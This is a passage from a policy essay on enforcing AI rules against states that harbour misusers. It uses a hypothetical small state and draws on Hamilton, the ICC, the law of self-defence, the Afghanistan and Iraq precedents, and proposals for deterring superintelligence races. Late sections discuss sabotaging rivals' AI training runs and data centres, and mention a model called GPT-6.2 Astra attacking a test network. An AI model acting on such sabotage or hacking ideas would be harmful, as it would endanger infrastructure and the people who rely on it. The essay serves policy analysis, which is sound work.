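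The objection applies well to the November chip rule. One American official judged that five countries were risky, and the rule took effect before the public could comment on it. It exempts many buyers with American headquarters, although the largest alleged smuggling scheme so far ran through an American company.

Equal standards would answer part of the objection. The FATF now assesses its own members the same way as other countries, and it has grey-listed Iceland, Turkey and South Africa. Under criteria adopted in 2024, it prioritises reviews of members and countries with large financial sectors, and it gives the poorest countries more time. It has never listed the United States, though its assessors found in 2016 that American rules on identifying the real owners of companies did not comply with its standards. Congress passed a law to fix this, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted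 American companies from it. Nearly every rich country outside the EU would fail an equal standard for AI if it required a testing body with the power to stop a dangerous model.

The American aviation regulator grades other countries' safety, but those countries can sometimes judge American planes too. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019, China grounded the American-certified plane within a day and the European Union followed. The United States grounded it only after them. This worked because China and Europe have large markets of their own. If Lomara refused to import American AI, its market would be too small to put much pressure on Washington.

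Small states therefore need a formal place in the system. Trager and colleagues would give seats on the governing board to states without frontier AI, alongside states that have it, technical experts and civil society. They also want safeguards against members using the organisation for unrelated political ends. A permissive host could still use its seat to protect itself. The FATF decides by consensus, and although it suspended Russia's membership in 2023, its members could not agree to Ukraine's repeated requests to blacklist Russia. Letting a state speak but not vote on its own case would help, though a host with powerful allies would still be hard to list.

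Appeals should go to a panel that neither the club nor the accused state appoints alone, and the state should not be listed until the panel decides, unless the danger is immediate. A state that wins its appeal may still be denied access. Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, won a case at the World Trade Organization against American restrictions on online gambling. In 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by $21 million a year, but the United States still did not open its market. A remedy for wrongly denied access to AI chips and markets would have to bind the supplier directly, for example by withdrawing the certificate of any state that ignored an appeal ruling.

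## Binding persons and firms instead of punishing states

Cutting off a country's trade hurts everyone who lives there, including people who have never heard of the hackers it shelters. Americans had a similar problem with their own states in the 1780s. Under the Articles of Confederation, which joined the thirteen states from 1781, Congress could ask a state for money or soldiers but couldn't tax or recruit anyone itself. The Constitution of 1787 replaced this system with a government whose laws applied to individuals. Alexander Hamilton explained the reasons for the change in the Federalist Papers.

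### Hamilton's argument

Hamilton argues in *The Federalist 15* that a law with no penalty for disobedience is only advice. Penalties can come from courts or from soldiers, and courts can punish people but cannot make a state obey. A union that gives orders to states must therefore go to war to enforce them or let each state ignore them.

Hamilton did not expect states to comply out of goodwill. He argued that people feel less shame when they share the blame, so an assembly will do things its members would be ashamed to do alone, and that people with power resent outside attempts to control them. Each state would also judge every request for itself, based on its local interests and with little idea of why the union had made it.

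States that paid would see others not paying, ask why they should pay more than their share, and cut their own contributions. In *The Federalist 16*, Hamilton calls this the natural death of a confederacy, because the complying states would rather copy the delinquents than fight them.

Hamilton argued that using force against member states would destroy a confederacy. Several states would usually be in default at once, and they would band together. A large state could also win over its neighbours or get help from a foreign power. To control the large states, the union would need a big permanent army. It couldn't afford one, and if it could, the army would turn it into a military despotism. Hamilton also observed that confederacies had rarely tried force except against their weaker members. An AI agreement would repeat this pattern if its members enforced it on small countries like Lomara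 but never on the United States or China.

Hamilton also saw that nobody could reliably tell whether a state was unable to pay or just unwilling. Any state that missed its payments could plead poverty, and the faction controlling Congress could accept the plea from its friends and reject it from its enemies. In *Federalist, no. 21*, he adds that the quotas were themselves unfair, because neither land values nor population measures what a state can afford. Enforcing them would have ruined some states and barely affected others.

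Hamilton concludes that the union must make laws for individuals and enforce them through courts, as each state already did. He thought a hostile state could still obstruct those courts, but much less easily than it could ignore a request. If a measure needs a state legislature to carry it out, the legislature can defeat it by doing nothing, or by passing a feeble law and pretending to comply. When a law applies directly to citizens, however, the state must resist openly, and its own judges and people may refuse to join in. A complicit host that pretends to be incapable therefore can't disguise its resistance as inaction if the law doesn't need it to act.

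Oliver Ellsworth made the moral case to Connecticut's ratifying convention in January 1788, arguing that an army sent against a state hurts the innocent along with the guilty, whereas a court singles out the person who broke the law.

A union can also punish member states without soldiers, though, by fining them or taking away privileges. Hamilton himself mentions both among the penalties that Congress lacked, and the European Union uses both against its members. In 2021 its Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day in a dispute over the discipline of judges, and when Poland didn't pay, the European Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. This worked without soldiers only because Poland received far more from the EU than it owed, so a union that gives its members little would struggle to enforce fines this way.

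### The requisitions that states ignored

Hamilton was campaigning for the Constitution, so his account needs checking. Estimates of how much the states paid differ widely. Financial History (2017) puts their payments at roughly half of what Congress asked for in 1781 and 1782. In *Darkness Before Dawn*, a chapter of a history of the Constitution, Max Farrand reports that Congress requested $10 million in 1782 and 1783 and had received less than $1.5 million by the end of 1783. The two estimates may cover different requests or count payments in goods differently, but by either one, Congress could not rely on the money.

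Historians have also looked at whether the states were unable or unwilling to pay. Dougherty (2000), in *The History of State Compliance*, finds that they were better able to raise money after the war but less inclined to send it. Cain and Dougherty (1999), in *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion*, study the uprising of indebted farmers in Massachusetts in 1786 and 1787, and conclude that the states could have paid for a national army and chose not to. Unwillingness therefore explains much of the shortfall, but historians reached this conclusion two centuries later, while Congress had to judge at the time, with every state pleading hardship.

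*An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009) uses records of troop requests and finds, with one caveat, that the American states contributed when the army was protecting their interests. A country sheltering hackers who attack only foreigners has no such motive.

Congress considered using force against the states. *Coercive Powers Amendment* (Ruppert 2015) describes an October 1780 resolution in which New York's Assembly wanted the army to march into any state that fell short on its contributions and make it pay. In March 1781, a committee of three, including Madison, proposed letting Congress use the army and navy against delinquent states and seize their citizens' ships and goods. Madison thought two or three armed vessels would usually be enough, because they could threaten a state's trade. A larger committee, with one member from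 each state, reduced the plan to wartime embargoes of up to sixty days that would apply equally to every state, but this version also failed.

By 1787 Madison had changed his mind. In the debate of 8 June, according to the record published by Teaching American History, he doubted that the union could ever enforce a decree against Massachusetts if a few neighbouring states helped it. Instead, he wanted a national veto over state laws, which the convention later rejected.

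Congress had also tried to reach individuals directly, through a 5% duty on imports. Ruppert reports that Rhode Island alone opposed it, which was enough to defeat it. A single state can therefore also block a move from commanding states to binding persons, if the move needs everyone's consent. The Constitution avoided this problem by taking effect among the states that ratified it once nine of the thirteen had done so. Rhode Island joined only in May 1790, days after the Senate voted to cut off its trade. An agreement on AI could likewise begin among willing states, with the rest facing a possible loss of trade.

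### Pennsylvania, the South and Prussia

The new government first tested its power over individuals in western Pennsylvania, where many people refused to pay a federal tax on whiskey. In 1794 a federal prosecutor obtained writs ordering more than sixty distillers to appear in court in Philadelphia, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Whiskey Rebellion Trials*. That summer hundreds of people attacked a federal tax inspector, and several people died in the violence that followed.

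Waxman (2018) explains in *Remembering the Whiskey Rebellion* that the law let President George Washington call out the state militias only after a judge had certified that the resistance was too strong for the ordinary courts. Washington asked Supreme Court justice James Wilson, who took a few days and seems to have asked for evidence. Pennsylvania's governor cooperated only after Washington's commissioners had tried to negotiate and failed. Close to 13,000 militiamen from four states then marched west, and the resistance dispersed. They arrested twenty suspects, ten of whom stood trial for treason, according to the Historical Society of Pennsylvania. The court convicted two, and Washington pardoned them.

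The episode only partly supports Hamilton. Serving court papers on some distillers ended up requiring a larger American force than Washington had led at Yorktown. But the force was not sent against Pennsylvania, whose own militia took part. The union put individuals on trial and didn't punish the state for failing to control them.

The method failed in 1861. Hamilton had relied on a state's judges and people to side with the union against a rebellious legislature. After Abraham Lincoln's election, the federal judge, district attorney and marshal in South Carolina all resigned, and President James Buchanan told Congress in December 1860 that nobody was left there to carry out federal law. Eleven states seceded, and more than 600,000 soldiers died in the war that followed. Hamilton had admitted that no government could prevent a feud that spread through a large part of a nation, and Ellsworth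 had said that no constitution could stop the states and the union from fighting if they wanted to.

The German Confederation, a league of several dozen states formed in 1815, had never tried to bind individuals. Its assembly, the Diet, consisted of envoys from member governments. If a member disobeyed, the Diet could order an "execution", in which other members' troops occupied its territory. This worked against weak members. In December 1863 Saxon and Hanoverian troops occupied Holstein, a member state whose ruler was the king of Denmark, and the Danish forces withdrew without a fight.

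Prussia was much stronger. In June 1866 Prussian troops forced Austria's governor out of Holstein, and Austria asked the Diet to act. The Spectator reported that week that the Diet had voted 9 to 6 to mobilise the federal army, the step before an execution, and that Prussia's envoy had at once declared the Confederation dissolved. The next day Prussia told Hanover, Saxony and Hesse-Kassel to take back their votes, disarm and join a new confederation under its leadership, according to Chest of Books' *Germany Part 14*. They refused, and Prussia invaded all three. John Osborne, writing for Dickinson College's House Divided project, notes that Hanover won a battle but had to surrender and ceased to exist as a separate kingdom. Prussia defeated Austria within weeks.

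Hamilton had predicted that the first war of this kind would probably dissolve the union, and in Germany it did. Hanover's fate is a warning to small states. If members of an AI agreement were asked to vote for action against a great power, the governments of that power's small neighbours would have to consider who would protect them afterwards.

### A member's right to help

Hamilton's other complaint in *Federalist 21* was that the Confederation did not promise to help states in trouble. A faction could overthrow a state's government by force without Congress intervening, and a despot in Massachusetts would have endangered New York and Connecticut. The Constitution therefore requires the union to protect each state against invasion and, if the state asks, against violence within its borders.

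The drafters of the U.S. Constitution debated whether the union needed a state's request before putting down a rebellion there. According to Teaching American History's *Friday August 17 debates in the federal convention of 1787*, Pinckney of South Carolina wanted no such requirement, and Luther Martin of Maryland replied that the state's consent should come first. The delegates agreed to drop the requirement when the legislature couldn't meet, but the whole clause then failed on a tie of four states to four. The final text lets the governor make the request when the legislature can't meet.

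An AI agreement could give its members the same right. Resolution 1540 does not, since no government has to answer a request made under it. If members had to provide investigators to any state that asked, a host that lacked the capacity to act could rely on them, and a host that never asked would find it harder to plead incapacity afterwards. But a complicit government won't ask, and a repressive one may call its critics terrorists to get help against them, so somebody outside the government would have to check the request. Hamilton intended the guarantee to work against rulers who seized power as well as against rebels, and insisted that it would not stop peaceful changes of government.

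### Neither a state nor an alliance

Deudney calls the early American union the "Philadelphian system", after the city where delegates drafted the Constitution. In *Binding sovereigns* (1996), he contrasts it with the "Westphalian" model that most scholars of international relations take for granted. That model, named after the European peace settlement of 1648, has hierarchy within states and anarchy between them.

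The early American union was neither an ordinary alliance nor an ordinary state. An alliance binds governments and leaves their citizens alone, but the union taxed distillers and tried them. It also lacked a state's monopoly of force. In 1794 the few hundred federal soldiers were mostly busy on the Ohio frontier, so the president had to call on the states for an army. Deudney argues in *The Philadelphian system* (1995) that the union kept a balance of power among its members, much as Europe's states did. He suggests the system may be relevant to the European Union and to the control of nuclear weapons.

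A union like this is attractive for dealing with havens because it could prosecute a person in Lomara without governing Lomara. But there are strong objections. Limits on what the union could do inside a state also protected slavery for some seventy years, and white settlers' governments restrained each other while taking land from Native nations that had no seat in the union. The states had also fought a war together and inherited English law, which 193 governments have not. Cruz Marquis and Christopher Coyne reject the idea that the system would work internationally, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *The Philadelphian System and International Federalism*. No body today could send a marshal to Lomara, though parts of the method do exist between countries.

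### Rules that already reach people across borders

The Hague Convention of 1970 against hijacking obliges a state that finds a suspected hijacker on its territory to extradite that person or pass the case to its own prosecutors, wherever the hijacking took place. Later treaties extended this duty to torture, terrorist bombings and the financing of terrorism. A state whose constitution bars the extradition of its citizens, such as Russia, can comply by prosecuting them at home. A UN convention against cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, includes a version of this duty for suspects whom a state won't extradite because they are its nationals.

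The duty to prosecute or extradite still falls on a government, so it can fail in the way Hamilton described. Hissène Habré, the former ruler of Chad, lived in Senegal for years after victims accused him of torture. Belgium asked for his extradition and then sued Senegal, and in 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Senegal had to prosecute or extradite him without further delay. Senegal and the African Union set up a special court, which sentenced him to life in prison in 2016, 16 years after a Senegalese judge first charged him. With a delay that long, the duty would be of very little use against five people making a virus.

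EU law goes further because it doesn't always have to work through national governments. In 1962 a Dutch transport firm, Van Gend en Loos, challenged a customs duty that the Netherlands had raised from 3% to 8% despite the EU's founding treaty. The Court of Justice ruled in 1963 that the treaty gave individuals rights that national courts had to uphold. Under this principle, called direct effect, a private firm can enforce the treaty against its own government in national courts. EU regulations also impose duties on firms directly. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, even if they are based outside the EU. However, the EU has no police force to collect the fines, so it depends on national courts and on firms wanting to keep selling in Europe.

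The International Criminal Court (ICC), which about 120 states have joined, tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. Its rule of complementarity leaves cases to national courts unless the state is unwilling or unable to investigate or prosecute genuinely. Signs of unwillingness include sham proceedings that shield the suspect, and unjustified delay. A state is unable if its justice system has collapsed or become unavailable to the point where it can't get hold of the suspect or the evidence. If no state is investigating, the ICC can take the case without deciding whether any state is unwilling or unable.

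The ICC's judges apply the rule person by person. In 2013 they let Libya try Muammar Gaddafi's intelligence chief, Abdullah al-Senussi, but kept the case against Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam. They found Libya unable to try Saif al-Islam because a militia was holding him and the government couldn't get him transferred.

The rule removes much of the difficulty that Hamilton saw in telling inability from reluctance. Congress needed to know the difference because it was deciding whether to attack a state. Under the ICC's rule, the case moves to another court either way and the state is not punished, so a mistake about its motives does far less damage. Governments also use the words "unwilling or unable" to claim a right of self-defence against a host state, and a mistake there could start a war.

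The ICC has no police either, and Libya never handed over Saif al-Islam Gaddafi. Mongolia, an ICC member, received Vladimir Putin in September 2024 and ignored the court's warrant for him. Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, seemed equally safe until he fell out with his successor's government, whose police arrested him in March 2025 and flew him to The Hague.

### Duties for those who handle chips and models

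The Hague Convention requires states to make hijacking a crime, but no treaty does the same for helping a small group misuse AI. A treaty that did could put duties on four kinds of people and firms.

| Who | Duty | What gives a foreign court a hold | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sellers | Record buyers, and report large batches that disappear | They need supplies from a few countries | Dealers in second-hand chips who use false names |
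| Data-centre operators | Know who rents their machines, and switch them off on a court's order | Foreign owners, customers and spare parts | Groups that own their machines |
| Developers | Have outsiders test models before release, protect the weights and report thefts | Sales abroad, and staff who travel | Firms that sell only at home |
| Those who publish weights | Publish only models that have passed the tests | Named staff, and the websites that store the files | Anonymous publishers, and anyone who already has a copy |

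Every member would define the offences in the same way, since most states extradite only for acts that are crimes in both countries. Any member that found a suspect, or the suspect's assets, would have to prosecute or hand over the case. If the suspect's own state held a sham trial or no trial, a common court could take over, as the ICC does. Certifying states, as Trager and colleagues propose, still penalises a whole country for its government's failure, whereas these rules would not penalise an honest chip importer in Lomara.

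The American prosecutions over smuggled servers target named people and have already produced a guilty plea, which shows that part of this approach can work. But they enforce only one country's rules, and a strong state that pursues people abroad on its own can dominate others almost as much as one that sends an army. In 1990 men paid by American agents kidnapped a Mexican doctor, Humberto Álvarez Machaín, whom the United States suspected of helping to torture one of its drug agents. Mexico protested. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that the kidnapping didn't prevent a trial, and the trial judge later acquitted him for lack of evidence. A treaty on AI should therefore bar trials that follow an abduction and give the accused a court that the arresting state doesn't control.

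The duty on those who publish weights is the hardest to justify. A university researcher who releases a harmless model should not need a licence from a committee in another country, and broad rules would give governments a pretext to prosecute people for sharing software. The duty could apply only to models whose measured ability in hacking or biology exceeds a set level. It would also have to take effect before publication, since convicting the publisher afterwards can't recall the files.

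### A host that refuses to help

Suppose Lomara's government had thrown away the panel's confidential notice and the attacks on the hospitals had continued. The machines belong to a hosting company whose parent firm is in a richer country that has joined the treaty.

A court in the richer country orders the parent company to hand over the records and shut down the machines. The parent has reason to obey. If it earns $300 million a year worldwide, a fine of 3% is $9 million. Even a 50% chance of paying that fine is an expected loss of $4.5 million, more than the $2 million a year that the subsidiary earns from the hackers. A local company with no assets abroad could ignore the same fine.

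The parent's engineers can probably shut the machines down remotely, so Lomara has to do something if it wants them to stay on. Say it sends police to take over the building and forbids the staff to obey foreign orders. The panel had started with a 50% chance that Lomara was incapable, 40% that it was permissive and 10% that it was complicit. It might expect a seizure like this 2% of the time from an incapable host, 20% from a permissive one and 70% from a complicit one. Then

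0.50 × 0.02 = 0.01, 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08, 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07.

These add up to 0.16, so the chance that Lomara is merely incapable falls to about 6%. The chance that it is permissive rises to 50%, and the chance that it is complicit rises to 44%. The wiped machines had left the panel unsure, but an open seizure nearly rules out incapacity. These figures quantify Hamilton's distinction between inaction and resistance.

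The hackers now work from their own machines in a flat in the capital. Courts abroad can freeze their money when it passes through a foreign exchange, and can issue warrants in case they travel. Results were mixed against REvil, the gang behind the Kaseya attack. Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian member, crossed into Poland in October 2021. Polish police arrested him, and an American court later sentenced him to more than 13 years in prison. American prosecutors also charged Yevgeniy Polyanin over REvil attacks, but he stayed in Russia. They seized $6.1 million linked to him but never caught him.

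A host state can also get its people back after they are convicted. In 2014, American agents arrested Roman Seleznev, a Russian who had stolen card details, in the Maldives with the local government's cooperation. Russia, where his father sat in parliament, called the arrest a kidnapping. An American court sentenced him to 27 years in prison, but he went home in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

The minister who protects Lomara's hackers is harder to prosecute than they are. Other governments can freeze a minister's foreign bank accounts, but the International Court of Justice ruled in 2002 that a serving foreign minister is immune from other countries' criminal courts. That immunity doesn't apply in the same way before an international court with jurisdiction, so a common court could charge some officials whom other countries' courts couldn't, though it would still need someone to arrest them.

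These measures raise costs for profit-seeking hackers and may eventually put some of them in prison. Their effect on the five people making a virus in their rented laboratory depends almost entirely on what the five still need from abroad. A DNA seller in another country can go to prison for skipping its checks, so most sellers will do them. But if the five already have their DNA and equipment, run a downloaded model on their own computers, want no money and don't plan to travel, they need no one whom a foreign court can punish. A warrant won't deter people who expect to die or to win, and no officer will serve it if Lomara's police protect them.

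## Using force against a host state

International law forbids almost all use of force against a host state, and governments that have used it against alleged havens since 2001 have had very mixed results. Force can still seem decisive, because soldiers could raid the laboratory without help from Lomara's police and seize the five people whom no court or export control can reach.

### What the UN Charter allows

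The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other, with two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force to keep the peace, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the decision. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the necessary measures. A state that relies on Article 51 must report to the Council immediately and may use only necessary and proportionate force.

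Most misuse of AI would fall below that threshold. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, reserves the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. Hackers who wipe out hospital appointments have probably not launched one, though hackers who kill many people might have. The virus is a harder case because no attack occurs until somebody releases it, and governments that accept self-defence before an attack usually require the attack to be imminent. The classic test, from an American diplomatic letter of 1841, is that the danger leaves "no moment for deliberation". Five people in their third month of laboratory work don't meet that test, and self-defence after they release the virus would come too late.

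In Resolution 1368, adopted on 12 September 2001, the Security Council recognised the right of self-defence and warned that anyone who had harboured the attackers would be held accountable. The Council named neither al-Qaeda nor Afghanistan, and it did not authorise force. Many lawyers nevertheless read the resolution as accepting that a private group can commit an armed attack. It did not settle whether the victim may strike only the group or also the government that shelters it.

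### When a group's attack counts as its host's

The ICJ has mostly treated self-defence as a matter between states, so lawyers have looked for ways to attribute a group's attack to its host state. *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors* (Tsagourias, 2025) examines the main ones. Under the general rules of state responsibility, a host is responsible for an attack if it instructed or directed the group, had "effective control" of the operation, or clearly adopted the attack as its own afterwards, which takes more than praise from its president.

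The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression offers a looser test, a state's "substantial involvement" in a group's attack. Tsagourias argues that the drafters meant this to cover even toleration. The ICJ has read it far more narrowly. In 1986 it considered an American claim that Nicaragua had given guerrillas in El Salvador weapons, training and safe havens. The court held that supplying weapons and logistical support was not an armed attack. Two judges dissented. One of them, Robert Jennings, objected that a state could now apparently do almost anything short of sending its own army without risking a lawful response.

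The Taliban probably did not attack the United States by the court's standard. They sheltered al-Qaeda and took its money, but bin Laden reportedly went ahead with the September 11 attacks against Mullah Omar's wishes. Russia's tolerance of ransomware crews is even further from meeting the standard. A complicit host that gives no orders is therefore fairly safe in law, and Tsagourias objects that this leaves most victims with no lawful defence.

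### The "unwilling or unable" doctrine

Some governments avoid the question of the host's guilt by holding that a state attacked by a group may strike it on the host's territory, without the host's consent, if the host is unwilling or unable to stop the group.

| Legal ground | What the attacked state must show | Whom it may strike |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The host directed or controlled the attack, or adopted it | The host |
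| Substantial involvement | On the ICJ's reading, the group acted as an arm of the host | The host |
| Unwilling or unable | The host cannot or will not stop the group | The group, on the host's territory |

The United States used the doctrine in September 2014 to justify bombing the Islamic State group (ISIL) in Syria. Tsagourias lists Canada, Turkey, Australia, Germany, Belgium and Norway among the states that later relied on it, openly or by implication. Mexico rejects it because Article 51 contains no such condition. Brazil, China, Sri Lanka and Vietnam are among the other states that have objected or expressed doubts. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has long opposed any reinterpretation of Article 51.

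Scholars disagree about how much support the "unwilling or unable" doctrine has among states. Deeks, in *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?*, sees a growing number of states that accept it. Brunnée and Toope, in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors*, counter that its few, mainly Western backers have not won the consistent and widespread support needed to change the law. Opinio Juris' *The Seemingly Inexorable March of "Unwilling or Unable" Through the Academy* (2015) blames scholars for citing each other until the doctrine looked settled, even though the first article in the chain had identified no state practice.

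The sceptics seem to have the better of the legal argument, since so many governments object. In practice, the doctrine also lets the state that wants to strike decide for itself whether the test is met, because nobody has defined "unwilling" or "unable" or fixed how much evidence either requires. Tsagourias would drop the test and allow self-defence against any armed attack, whoever commits it, treating the breach of the host's sovereignty as an excusable side effect. The attacked state would then not have to judge the host's motives. But an honest host still wouldn't know how long it has to act before the attacked state strikes, because Tsagourias leaves the requirement of necessity for others to discuss.

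*Self-Defense Without Consent* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that the use of force without a host state's consent is spreading. It calls the result "selective sovereignty", meaning that governments affirm every state's territorial integrity but apply the principle unevenly. Non-Western states use such force too. Iran has attacked Kurdish groups in Iraq on the ground that Baghdad could not control them. In September 2025 Israel bombed Hamas leaders in Qatar, which was hosting them as a mediator, but missed the most senior ones. The Security Council condemned the attack without naming Israel.

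Pakistan's dispute with Afghanistan fits both parts of the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. The Pakistani Taliban (TTP) attack Pakistan from Afghan soil, by some estimates more than 600 times in 2025. Monitors reporting to the UN Security Council (2025) thought Afghanistan's Taliban rulers were unlikely to act against the TTP, and perhaps incapable of it. After an ambush killed 11 Pakistani soldiers that October, Pakistan reportedly carried out air strikes, and border closures cost the Afghan economy about $1 million a day. By mid-2026 the Afghan Taliban still supported the TTP, though they had moved 2,000 of its fighters and their relatives away from the border and privately warned the group to hold back, according to a Hong Kong college's summary, *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*.

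### Afghanistan after 2001

American and British aircraft began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October 2001, after the Taliban refused to hand over bin Laden. Afghan opponents of the Taliban, backed by American air power, took Kabul in November, and the Taliban lost Kandahar in December. Al-Qaeda lost its camps, its access to a state airline, and a government it could pay for protection. It has not since carried out an attack on the scale of September 11.

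Al-Qaeda survived by scattering. Bin Laden escaped over the mountains into Pakistan, and others went to Pakistani cities or Iran. Pakistani officers arrested Ramzi Binalshibh, the plot's go-between, in Karachi in 2002 and Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who had devised it, in Rawalpindi in 2003. Both planners had escaped the war but were caught through ordinary arrests in a country with a working police force. But al-Qaeda also found a smaller haven in Pakistan's tribal areas, and at least two of the four men who bombed London in July 2005 had trained in Pakistan. American forces did not reach bin Laden until 2011.

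The war in Afghanistan killed well over 100,000 people, and the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021. Within a year, an American drone strike killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in a house there.

The UN Security Council's monitors do not believe the Taliban's claim that al-Qaeda is not in Afghanistan. They report that the Taliban still host and support the group while keeping tight control of it, that senior al-Qaeda commanders live in Kabul, and that some members have government posts. In February the monitors told the UN Security Council (2026) that al-Qaeda trains other groups in Afghanistan and still wants to carry out "spectacular" attacks abroad. Its central leaders are isolated, however, and its branches in Yemen and West Africa are gaining strength. The summary of the mid-2026 report also mentions a new al-Qaeda training camp in the eastern province of Nuristan.

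The monitors also think that the Taliban curb al-Qaeda's activities abroad because they know that hosting it is dangerous. The memory of the 2001 invasion may well be part of the reason. If so, the invasion achieved some deterrence, at an enormous toll in lives and money, but that deterrence has mainly benefited distant countries like the United States. The Taliban give far more freedom to the TTP, whose victims are in neighboring Pakistan.

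### Iraq in 2003

The case for invading Iraq rested mainly on weapons, and secondarily on the claim that Iraq was a haven for terrorists. The American government said that Saddam Hussein was hiding chemical and biological weapons and might pass them to terrorists. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the Security Council that Iraq harboured the network of a Jordanian militant, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq the previous November, had found no stockpiles and wanted some more months to continue their work. The United States and Britain failed to win the Council's approval and invaded in March, claiming authority from resolutions passed over Iraq's 1990 seizure of Kuwait.

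American-led investigators searched for more than a year and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not revived its nuclear programme. The claim that Iraq had germ laboratories in trucks came largely from one Iraqi engineer in Germany, who later admitted inventing it.

This error matters for AI because a government would have much the same kind of evidence about a virus laboratory. The laboratory would be small and look like a medical one, and it might move, so the government would depend on informants and intercepted messages. The United States had made a similar mistake on a smaller scale in August 1998, when it destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan with cruise missiles after a soil sample suggested nerve gas. It never proved that the factory had made any.

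The invasion also helped create the kind of haven Powell had described. Zarqawi's network grew in the disorder, joined al-Qaeda in 2004 and later became ISIL, which seized Mosul in 2014. Force worked better against ISIL, when the host government was on the same side and its soldiers could hold the ground afterwards. Iraqi troops, with foreign air support that their government had requested, retook the territory by the end of 2017, and the UN Security Council's monitors report that ISIL's attacks in Iraq in 2025 were at an all-time low.

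### Sabotage as a deterrent between rivals

Proposals to use force over AI mostly concern great powers racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state raced for a lead that would let it dominate the others, or risked losing control of its AI, its rivals would disable the project, so a state that expects this has little reason to race. The rivals might begin with spying and covert sabotage of training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on power or cooling, and eventually bomb the data centre.

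The threat is credible because the largest data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one underground would take three to five times as long. To keep the standoff from accidentally becoming a war, they want governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance, build data centres far from cities and open them to inspection.

A haven offers very few targets for this threat. Twenty chips in a flat are a small target, and people who want to do one terrible thing have no long-term project to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish rogue actors from states, arguing that rogue actors are less predictable, so governments should limit what such actors can do by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into the models. A strong state could still threaten the host, but it would have to threaten something the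 host values more than a few chips, and carrying out that threat would harm everyone who lives there. The threat would also be one-sided, because Lomara cannot sabotage an American data centre.

Cheap hacking could also upset the standoff between the rivals. If small groups could do to real data centres what GPT-6.2 Astra did to AISI's test network, one of them might wreck a Chinese training run from a rented machine in Lomara, and Beijing might well blame Washington.

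### Force in a proposed AI treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that could use force as a last resort. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and requires any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be kept in a monitored facility. If credible evidence shows that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of these rules, any member may act to prevent it, even against a state that never joined. A member that withdraws must give up its large chip clusters during a one-year notice period and can still be targeted afterwards.

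Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. They may then sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb hardware, but may not annex territory or use the action as a pretext for changing the government. The acting state must publish its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the agreement's Executive Council reviews the action after it has begun.

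The draft cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and argues that the scale and speed of the danger may require pre-emptive action. A strike on a member could at least be defended on the basis that the member had agreed to the treaty. But a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not joined it, and the Charter overrides any conflicting treaty. A strike on a non-member would therefore depend on treating a training run as an actual or imminent armed attack, which few governments would accept today.

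Scher and colleagues mention the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998 as a precedent, but not the 2003 invasion. The bombing is a less encouraging precedent than they suggest. UN inspectors left just before it and did not return for almost four years, during which foreign governments knew less and less about what Iraq had. The strikes on Iran in June 2025, which they also cite, had a similar effect. Months later, international inspectors still could not account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

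The agreement would barely reach the groups this inquiry began with. A group running one of the largest open-weight models on ten or twenty modern chips could well break the 16-chip rule, but the draft permits force only against work aimed at superintelligence, so making a virus would not qualify. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their framework concentrates on training. They write that if somebody has already trained a model that can cause catastrophe just by being run, controls would have to cover running it too, and would be more invasive. Their plan depends on stopping before anyone trains such a model.

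### Whether fear of the outcome is enough

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubt that an agreement on superintelligence needs strong enforcement. They argue that a race could lead to war, loss of control of the AI, or the end of liberal democracy in the winning country, so each state would rather hold back if the others do. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In their example, two states get 10 points each if both hold back and 1 point each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets none.

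Let p be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is the better choice when

10p > 1 + p,

which means whenever p is above one-ninth, or about 11%. The figures are only an illustration, but they show why Katzke and Futerman think that imperfect inspection would do. A little trust goes a long way when racing is so bad, and the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough".

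Hendrycks and colleagues predict the opposite, that states will break treaties not backed by a threat of force. Who is right depends on whether leaders see the danger the same way. A government that thinks it can control superintelligence and rule with it would score racing far above 2 points, and if the score rose above 10, it would race whatever the others did.

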